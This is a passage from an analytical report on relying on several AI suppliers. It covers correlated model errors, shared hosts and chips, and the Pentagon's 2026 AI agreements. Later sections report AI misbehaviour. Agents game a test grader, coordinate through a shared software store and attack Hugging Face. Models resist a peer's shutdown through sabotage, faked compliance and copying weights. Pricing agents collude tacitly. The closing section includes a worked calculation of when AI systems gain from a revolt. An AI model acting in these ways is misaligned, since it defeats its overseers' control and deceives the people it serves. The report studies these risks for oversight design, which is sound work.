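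*Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (Jack, Lehman and colleagues, June 2026) found less agreement between suppliers when OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were asked to recommend products. Only about 35 percent of the brands that either company's models recommended for a request appeared on both lists. When the researchers put the same request to the same model twice, the overlap was 50 to 61 percent, so changing supplier altered the recommendations more than asking again did.

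The researchers also looked at brands that neither supplier recommended. They sorted the failures by stage: the brand never came up, it came up in the search but not in the answer, or the answer mentioned it without recommending it. The two suppliers' models failed at the same stage in 95.1 percent of the 7,763 cases. The models seemed to leave out the same brands even when they recommended different ones.

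Chance alone would have produced most of that agreement. Each supplier's models failed to find the brand in about 96 or 97 percent of these cases, so two unrelated systems with the same failure rates would have agreed 93 percent of the time. Where at least one supplier's models found the brand, agreement fell to 14.9 percent.

Jack and colleagues give more weight to a different pattern. Agreement rose from 81 percent for leading brands to 99.6 percent for small regional ones. But this could have the same explanation, because each model is more likely to miss an obscure brand anyway. The researchers work at a company called Unusual and wrote the study to advise brands that want AI to recommend them, so they had little reason to ask whether two models would make good backups for each other.

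The difference in choices may still be valuable to a government. An analyst who asks two models for possible targets of a cyberattack would probably get a longer list than by asking one. But a target missing from both lists isn't necessarily safe, because both models could easily miss something obscure.

### What counts as too much agreement

Much of this research tests whether models agree more than independent models would. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) argues that the answer depends on how researchers define "independent" and which models and questions they include. Nikhil Garg also worked on *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, so the newer paper partly criticizes his own earlier method.

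Their first point is that models can fail together because some questions are harder than others. Suppose no model misses any of the easy questions that make up half of a test, and each model misses half of the remaining hard questions at random. Each model is then wrong on 25 percent of the whole test. If their errors were independent across the test, two models would both be wrong on 6.25 percent of the questions. Instead, both are wrong on 12.5 percent, which gives an error correlation of a third, although the models share nothing except the test.

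To allow for this, Jo and colleagues used a method from educational testing called item response theory. It estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty, and uses them to predict how likely the model is to answer correctly. They treated each answer option separately, so the method could also allow for wrong answers that most models are prone to choose. They then measured only the agreement that these predictions didn't explain.

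Accounting for question difficulty eliminated most of the excess agreement on the Helm questions and made it slightly negative for some pairs of models. On the Hugging Face questions, the excess agreement shrank but did not disappear.

A researcher could keep adjusting the baseline for more causes of agreement until no agreement was left to explain. Jo and colleagues prove that for any pattern of right and wrong answers, some baseline makes the models look independent. In the extreme case, the baseline gives each question a hidden type that determines which models will get it right, so it accounts for every shared error. The researcher must therefore decide in advance which causes of agreement count as ordinary, and give reasons.

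The choice of models matters because researchers have to estimate a question's difficulty from the models' own answers. A question that every OpenAI model gets wrong looks hard to a researcher who tested only those models, but if other companies' models answer it easily, the failure looks like a weakness that OpenAI's models share.

Jo and colleagues saw this in the Helm data. When they included only OpenAI's models, the models hardly seemed correlated, though they probably have similar designs and training data. The correlation appeared as the researchers added models from other companies. They got the same result with 57 simple programs that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, and in that case they knew which programs were built alike.

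This makes similarity hard to detect when almost all the models are similar. If all the leading developers' models had the same blind spot, a test of only those models would classify the affected questions as difficult. The researchers therefore reach no verdict on whether the Helm models are nearly independent or so alike that the data can't reveal it. They conclude that some shared structure exists among the more varied Hugging Face models, because those models fell into two groups that seemed to follow who had built them rather than what subjects they were good at.

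The format of a test can create agreement too. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) searched the answers of 24 models for groups of questions that they tended to get right or wrong together. Beyond overall skill, the largest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters. A model that picks C when unsure, for example, will do well on questions where C is correct. When Ali rotated the options, the preference stayed with the letter. One small model caused most of this effect, and only a marginal pattern remained after Ali removed it.

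How much the objection matters to a buyer depends on the decision. A ministry that wants to know how often it will be left without a correct answer needs only to count the cases where both its models fail, even if they fail because the cases are hard. Likewise, the anti-missile programs would have failed to protect anyone on those inputs, whether or not difficulty was the cause.

The baseline helps the ministry decide whether to change suppliers. If difficulty explains most joint failures, a third company's model will probably fail on the same cases, and the ministry may do better to spend the money on human experts. If the ministry's two models share a weakness that other models don't have, another supplier could help. To find out, the ministry has to test models beyond those it plans to buy, ideally including some from unusual sources.

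A buyer should test suppliers' systems for shared failures on its own work, because the correlation between failures varies from task to task. The sample needn't be enormous. In 1,000 checked cases, two systems that each fail 5 percent of the time would fail together about 2 or 3 times if their failures were independent, and about 26 times if the correlation were 0.5.

### Choosing models that fail differently

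A buyer would like to know in advance which two models are least likely to make the same mistakes. Tieman and Markou proposed a test for this in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (September 2026). The test needs only the text that models produce, so a government could use it on models whose developers keep their training data and internal workings secret.

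The researchers collected about 50 answers from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. They then measured how well one model's text helped a computer program compress another's. Compression exploits patterns, so two texts take up less space together if the models arrange words in similar ways. The researchers repeated the measurement with the characters scrambled so that they could remove the part of the effect that came only from how often each model used each character.

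The researchers compared all 703 pairs of models and then checked whether the measure predicted shared errors on ten other benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, science and reasoning. Each model answered each question five times. They scored shared wrong answers on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is the maximum.

The pairs of models with the most similar writing patterns averaged 0.167, about twice the 0.086 average for the least similar pairs. Scores hardly varied with how similar the models' answers were in meaning, at 0.141 for the most similar pairs and 0.139 for the least similar. Two models can therefore express different opinions and still make the same mistakes.

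The relationship is weak for any particular pair of models. After controlling for the models' ability and the similarity of meaning, the rank correlation between the new measure and shared errors was −0.216. The correlation was negative on all ten benchmarks, but clear enough to rule out zero on only four. Even the most different pairs shared more wrong answers than chance would predict.

Tieman and Markou call a supplier's name a weak guide to independence, based on earlier studies such as the one by Kim and colleagues. Their own analysis compares the new measure with ability and meaning but not with the supplier's name, so it doesn't show whether the measure or the name would serve a buyer better. Still, Kim and colleagues found that a shared company added only 2.2 points on Helm, which suggests that the name leaves a lot out.

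The difficulty objection also applies here in part. The chance baseline allows for wrong answers that attract many models, but it uses each model's error rate across the whole test, so hard questions could still make two models' failures seem more related than they are. The study also leaves open whether a team of models chosen for their differences would work better. A ministry could use the measure to shorten a list of candidates, then count joint failures on its own cases before signing a contract.

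### Refusals, sabotage and hidden aims

The formula for joint failure applies to any event that either happens or doesn't, but each kind of failure has its own correlation. If two models share half their mistakes on science questions, we can infer little from that about whether both would refuse the same order or whether the same person has subverted both. A government that fears a secret loyalty therefore can't get the correlation it needs from these studies.

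Refusals depend partly on the limits each developer builds into its models, so two models could make nearly identical mistakes in chemistry while only one declines to plan an attack. Two very different models could also both decline because their developers chose the same limits. A ministry can measure this overlap directly by giving every model the same list of lawful but sensitive orders and recording which orders each one refuses. It would have to repeat the test after each model update.

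Sabotage is harder to measure than ordinary mistakes, which occur whenever their cause is present, because a saboteur can choose when to act. Even a random fault that affects one input in ten million would have about a 90 percent chance of escaping the million tests that Knight and Leveson ran. A hidden instruction that responds only to a particular phrase might never appear in random tests, however many are run. Two models could therefore have uncorrelated errors on every benchmark and still obey the same person during a coup.

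A disloyal system that recognised a test could also make a few harmless mistakes that its partner didn't. The two would then look more independent than they were, and a buyer selecting models for low error correlation might choose that pair.

Error studies are more relevant to whether one model would detect another's sabotage. If a model checking another's work tends to accept wrong answers it would have given itself, a saboteur could hide harmful work among such mistakes. A government could test for this by having engineers plant sabotaged code or false reports in one model's output, then counting how many the other model caught. This would measure the second model's protection against sabotage more directly than shared exam mistakes do, but only for tricks the engineers had thought of.

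## Shared inputs, shared shocks and coordination between systems

Two AI models can have very different weaknesses and still fail at the same time because both run in one company's data centre. They could also both work well but act together against the buyer. Comparing their answers to test questions would reveal neither danger, so the buyer also has to find out what each supplier depends on and how the systems behave when they interact.

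### Eight agreements and five developers

The eight companies that agreed in May 2026 to put their AI on the Pentagon's classified networks are a useful list to check. Some were still settling the details when the Pentagon announced the deals, according to Breaking Defense.

Nvidia and Reflection make open models. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX sell proprietary ones. SpaceX now includes xAI, as the Office of Senator Warren's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) points out. Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle are best described as infrastructure companies. By this count, five of the eight companies are developers.

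Five is the safer number for planning, but the number could be higher because Amazon and Microsoft have trained models too. The Department of War promised that all eight would provide resources to "deploy their capabilities", which could mean a model, a data centre or chips.

Different problems shorten the list in different ways:

| Problem | Separate sources among the eight companies |
|---|---|
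| A developer refuses to serve or withdraws its model | Five developers, or seven with Amazon and Microsoft |
| A cloud host fails or loses its security approval | Four large hosts: Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle |
| Companies can't get enough new chips | Four chip designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon and Microsoft), but mainly one manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan |
| Someone plants false text on the public web | Possibly only one, since developers collect much of the same text |

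The four hosts are the same companies that share the Pentagon's main cloud contract, so the AI agreements brought in new developers but no new large host.

Some of the companies also own stakes in others. Nvidia backs Reflection, and Microsoft is a large shareholder in OpenAI. These ties could matter in a dispute, though they don't make the companies' models alike. If the government fell out with Nvidia, it might also lose Reflection's help, so a cautious planner would count four developers.

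A company can also have leverage through a different product. SpaceX supplies Grok and launches many of the military's satellites. After Elon Musk's threat to retire the Dragon spacecraft, a Pentagon official who wanted to drop Grok would also have to consider the military's reliance on SpaceX launches, even with four other developers ready to replace Grok.

Nvidia has given up some of the leverage that Anthropic used. It agreed not to restrict the Pentagon's use of its models beyond what American law and the Constitution require, according to Waters (2026) in *Pentagon Broadens AI Partnerships With Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia, Oracle and Others*. Nvidia therefore has no contractual ground for stopping a lawful use.

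### Hosts, chips and training data

A second model gives less protection against outages if it runs on the same host as the first. Suppose a ministry uses two models, each unavailable 1 percent of the time because of independent faults, and each host is down 0.5 percent of the time. If both models run on one host, the ministry has no model for about 45 hours a year. If they run on separate hosts that fail independently, that falls to about 2 hours. Adding a third model to the shared host would save less than an hour, so the ministry would do much better to pay for a second host.

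AI suppliers can share a component that customers never see. On 18 November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, a company that carries and filters traffic for many websites, cut many people off from both ChatGPT and Claude. Cloudflare traced the fault to a file that its software used to recognise automated visitors. The file had doubled in size and exceeded a limit, which crashed the software across its network. Most traffic was flowing again about three hours later. A customer who paid for both services could have lost access to both, even though neither developer's model had failed.

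That fault would probably not have affected the Pentagon's secret networks, because users reach them over private connections. But secret networks have shared parts of their own. If every model is behind the same login system, for example, one fault in that system cuts off access to all of them.

Chip shortages take longer to affect a buyer. If TSMC's factories stopped tomorrow, the chips already in data centres would keep running models. But the buyer would lose room to grow, including the spare capacity that a standby needs when it takes over. Suppliers would also have to decide which customers to serve first, and they might all choose the same ones. A fault in the software that controls the chips could spread much faster, because many data centres may install the same update in the same week.

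Shared training data is harder for a buyer to trace. Developers gather much of their text from the public web, so a person who plants false or malicious pages there can reach several models without infiltrating any of the companies. Buying several models that learned from the same public pages therefore gives less protection against a secret loyalty, even if their developers compete.

Developers can also train a model on a rival's answers, a practice called distillation. The developer sends the rival's model many questions and trains its own model to give similar replies. This is cheaper than paying experts to write good answers, but the new model may learn the old one's mistakes. If the rival's model consistently overstates the range of a certain missile, the copy may do so too, and an analyst who compares their answers would not see a discrepancy that reveals the error.

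Some models from unrelated companies give almost identical wrong answers, as one from Google and one from Writer did. Copying could explain this, though for that pair it is only a guess. Some copying is accidental, because the web now contains a great deal of AI-written text. A developer that copied a rival on purpose may have broken the rival's terms of use and would have good reason not to disclose it. A government could require suppliers to declare in their contracts which other models' outputs they trained on, and cancel the contract if the declaration was false.

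### The incidents and pauses of 2026

Between July and September 2026 the public learned that models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had each reached outside systems during tests. In OpenAI's case, agents broke into Hugging Face. The Decoder reported that METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, had recorded dozens more incidents of misbehaviour across all the major AI companies.

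The Meta and Google cases involved the same contractor, Irregular. Developers can share the companies that test their models, so a gap in one contractor's test environment may let models from two developers get out in the same month. A government that suspended both models while it investigated would lose two suppliers because of one contractor's mistake.

Similar training may be a more important common cause. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to fool the program that marked their work. If all developers reward their models for passing automatic tests, they may all produce models that look for ways around the tests. METR has urged companies to log such incidents and investigate how the motives behind the worst ones arose from training and from the conditions the models worked in. A buyer needs this information to tell whether four incidents had a common cause.

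OpenAI and Anthropic also paused some of their training, in overlapping periods. For a buyer, this was a shared shock to future models, but it did not necessarily affect the models already in use, which can keep running while training is paused. OpenAI gained users during this time because ChatGPT joined GenAI.mil at the end of August.

A buyer would therefore probably have kept its service whether it had several suppliers or only OpenAI, so the pauses are poor evidence for or against multi-sourcing as a way to keep a service running. But they do show that two leading developers can slow down at the same time, so a government waiting for one company's improved model can't assume that another company will deliver one instead.

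Delaying a new version of a service usually does much less harm than interrupting the service. Suppose a service is worth 100 a month to a ministry and the next version would be worth 105. The ministry loses 5 if a pause delays the new version by a month, but 100 if it loses the service for a month. The delay matters more if the ministry is in the middle of replacing a supplier and the new supplier has paused work on the version it promised.

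It would be more serious if several developers had to withdraw models already in use because they discovered, for example, that a training method they all used had produced models that could escape from the networks they ran on. A government with contracts for all of those models could lose them within days. It could keep running its own copy of an open-weight model, but if that model had the same fault, the government would still be exposed to the danger.

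### Pricing agents that avoid competing

In the cases so far, the systems failed together without interacting. They might also respond to one another in ways that hurt the buyer. Researchers have studied this most closely in pricing, because companies have begun to let AI agents set prices.

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two AI agents set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. Each agent saw both firms' past prices and its own firm's sales and profits, and wrote notes to itself for the next round. The researchers told each agent to maximise long-run profit but did not suggest cooperating with the competitor. The agents could communicate only through their prices.

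In the original runs, the agents used OpenAI's GPT-4 and quickly settled on prices above the competitive level. The researchers repeated the experiment in February 2026 with the newer GPT-5.2. Each unit cost 1 to make, the competitive price was 1.47, and a monopolist that owned both firms would have charged 1.92. The agents charged 1.79 on average, and their profits were about 43 percent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

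The agents' notes help to explain this. Most of those that mentioned price wars were about avoiding one. To test whether such statements affected prices, the researchers reset earlier runs to a particular round and replaced the agent's plan with a sentence advising it to avoid a price war. The agent then charged substantially more. The agents also tended to answer a competitor's price cut with cuts of their own over several rounds, which gave both sides a reason not to cut prices first.

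Small changes in the instructions had a large effect on prices. Prices were lower, though still above the competitive level, when the instructions mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. Neither version contained anything a government lawyer would recognise as an invitation to collude, so a buyer can't rule out high prices by reading the instructions that suppliers give their agents.

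Fish and colleagues also had agents bid against each other to buy an item in repeated auctions. Agents told that lower bids mean lower payments often bid well below the item's value and kept 11.5 percent of that value as profit on average, compared with 0.6 percent for agents told that higher bids win more often. In a government auction the lowest bid wins instead, but the suppliers on the Pentagon's cloud contract do compete for one order after another. If they let AI agents prepare their bids, the agents would have the repeated contact that makes this behaviour possible.

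Both agents in these experiments used the same OpenAI model, so the results don't show how agents from different developers would treat each other. *Who Leads and Who Collects (2026)* tested this by putting Gemini, Claude, GPT and DeepSeek agents in one market with four firms, using each developer's cheapest model with as little reasoning as possible. It found that "heterogeneity as such does not reduce collusion."

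Agents built on different models may still keep prices high, even though they might be expected to compete harder because an agent can predict a copy of itself more easily than a different model. One agent may tend to hold its price high while the others tend to follow. If the first charges 10 and the others charge 9.50, all of them may earn more than they would in a price war, and the followers may earn the most.

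*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion (2026)* reached a less worrying conclusion. Pairs of "patient" agents, which value later profits, kept prices above the competitive level. Differences between the agents weakened this effect, although differences in model size alone did not. These findings could fit together if differences in the agents' goals, but not in who built them, bring high prices down. This is only a possible explanation, because the experiments used different models and markets.

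The same study found that telling the agents to avoid collusion brought prices down sharply. A government could require suppliers to include such an instruction, or to have people rather than agents set their bids. Otherwise it might pay for a second supplier, only for the two to act almost as a bloc, so that the second adds little to the government's bargaining power.

Each agent was doing what its own firm wanted by keeping prices high, so these results offer little guidance on whether two systems would deceive the companies that run them.

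### Models that protect other models

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* studied behavior closer to that danger. It tested whether AI models would protect another model from being shut down, even against the user's instructions. The researchers told each model about its past dealings with the other but never asked it to help.

All eight models, which came from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and three Chinese developers, protected the other model from shutdown in some of the tests. Some deliberately put errors in their answers or changed system settings to disable the shutdown. Others pretended to comply, or tried to copy the other model's weights to another computer. The highest rate was 99 percent. Models protected a peer more if it had cooperated with them, but they also protected one they recognised as uncooperative.

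The tendency therefore appears in models from six developers. Whether one developer's model protects another's is a separate question, and the one that matters most to a government that uses Gemini to check ChatGPT. To test this, the government would have to tell each checker which company's model it was checking and see whether that changed its reports.

Whether buying a checker from another company helps depends on why models protect each other. Fortune (2026) reported that the researchers suggested the models may have learned from human writing to protect others, or may have "a general aversion to causing perceived harm to other agents". In either case, a checker might protect any model, whoever built it, and switching suppliers would help little. But if models mainly protect those that resemble themselves, a different developer's checker would be much safer.

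A government could also avoid telling the checker what is at stake. An inspector who knows that a bad report will end a colleague's career may go easy on him. Similarly, a model might mark work more honestly if it doesn't know that another model produced it or that a low mark could lead to a shutdown. This approach is worth testing, but it probably becomes less reliable as models get better at guessing the purpose of a question.

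### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face is the clearest case so far of AI agents organising themselves against their instructions on a large scale. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reconstructed how it happened in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration in the OpenAI* (2026).

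On 8 July OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on a set of hacking exercises. Each agent had to break into a target program and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but they all downloaded software from the same internal store. Some agents had received impossible tasks by mistake. While looking for a way to cheat, they noticed traces of other agents in the store, and one began leaving messages there in the names of folders it created.

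Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had joined in. By 13 July, about 1,200 had used this message board and posted over 70,000 messages and files. They worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks, but they wrongly believed that the marking program would also check the record of their actions and reject flags obtained by cheating. Hundreds then worked on ways to fool the program or alter the record. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, which seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the marking worked.

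The agents divided this work among themselves and together achieved things that none could have achieved alone. One coordinator sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board during its active periods, and agents that received assignments often passed parts of them on. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments whose results would help the others.

The investigators had to rely on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read much of the material. Their data left out a small part of the activity, and OpenAI could remove confidential details from their report. Still, they had the messages themselves and about 1,300 records of what agents did and reasoned, which is far better evidence than a laboratory demonstration with two or three models.

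All the agents ran on OpenAI models, though not all on the same one. The case is therefore strong evidence that copies and closely related models can coordinate, but it doesn't show that Grok would conspire with ChatGPT. It also shows how easily an overlooked connection can undo isolation. For example, a government that ran five developers' agents on one network might let them all download software from the same approved store, because that is cheaper and makes the software easier to inspect.

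The agents also had an unusually strong reason to cooperate, because many of them faced impossible tasks marked by the same program. Agents from different developers would have a similar reason to cooperate if a government gave them all the same targets and the same automatic marker. The government could weaken that reason by giving them different tasks and having different people or programs judge the results.

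### Drexler's argument and the replies

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, argued that people can prevent AI systems from conspiring even if the systems are far more capable than any human. He wanted to use such systems to answer difficult questions without trusting any one of them. Some would propose answers and others would look for faults. A deception would succeed only if the critics joined in, so the designer has to make that unlikely.

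He lists conditions that make a conspiracy harder. It helps to have many systems that differ from one another, arranged so that a single refusal ruins the plot. The systems should have few ways to communicate and know little about one another's situation. They should also make separate decisions instead of dealing with each other repeatedly, so that none can build trust or punish a traitor.

| Condition | OpenAI's agents in July 2026 | Several developers' models in one government |
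|---|---|---|
| Many separate systems | Over a thousand agents, but from one developer | About five developers |
| One refusal ruins the plot | No, since the others could continue | Yes, if any checker can alert a person |
| Different designs and aims | Several related models with the same kind of task | Different designs, but similar training data |
| Few ways to communicate | Intended, but the shared store provided one | Possible, at some cost in usefulness |
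| Single decisions | No, the work lasted for days | Yes for one-off checks, no for long-running agents |

The attack is weak evidence against Drexler's argument, because OpenAI's agents met few of his conditions. It is stronger evidence that the conditions are hard to maintain, since OpenAI intended to meet at least one of them and failed.

Using more systems raises the chance that at least one will report a plot. Suppose each system has a 20 percent chance of reporting it, whatever the others do. The chance that none reports it is 64 percent with two systems, 33 percent with five and about 1 percent with twenty. A government that runs twenty copies of one model may get only one independent chance of a report, because copies tend to make the same choice. If it buys from five developers, it gets at most five independent chances.

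Critics reply that highly capable systems would find a way to cooperate whenever they all stood to gain, even if they wanted different things. Suppose each of two systems gets 10 units of what it values under human control, and would have an even chance of taking 100 after a successful revolt. If a failed revolt leaves them with nothing, each gains on average from trying whenever the chance of success is above 20 percent. They would refuse only if their goals were so opposed that each would rather lose everything than let the other win, and nobody knows how to train models to have such goals.

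The critics also expect capable systems to predict one another without exchanging messages. If each can work out that the others would join a revolt, cutting their communications doesn't help. Drexler's condition about limited knowledge partly addresses this, because a system that doesn't know which others are watching can't safely assume they will all cooperate. But language models learn from much of the same text, including text about one another, so their developers may find it hard to limit what they know.

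Another objection comes from politics, where authoritarian rulers often keep their inner circle small because a large one gives a rebel more possible allies. Drexler's supporters can reply that a large conspiracy also has more potential traitors. Which effect is larger depends on how many participants the plot needs. Adding systems makes a plot harder if it needs all of them, but creates more opportunities if it needs any two, since five systems offer ten possible pairs and two systems offer only one.

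Drexler argues only that some arrangements of systems can resist conspiracy, so an example of systems that conspired does not refute him. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, a later restatement of his argument, examines what conditions would make conspiring a losing strategy even for completely selfish systems. A government needs to know whether its own arrangement meets those conditions, and a list of eight suppliers doesn't show whether most of them are met. Each check that could raise an alarm needs its own route to a person, one that the systems under suspicion can't block.
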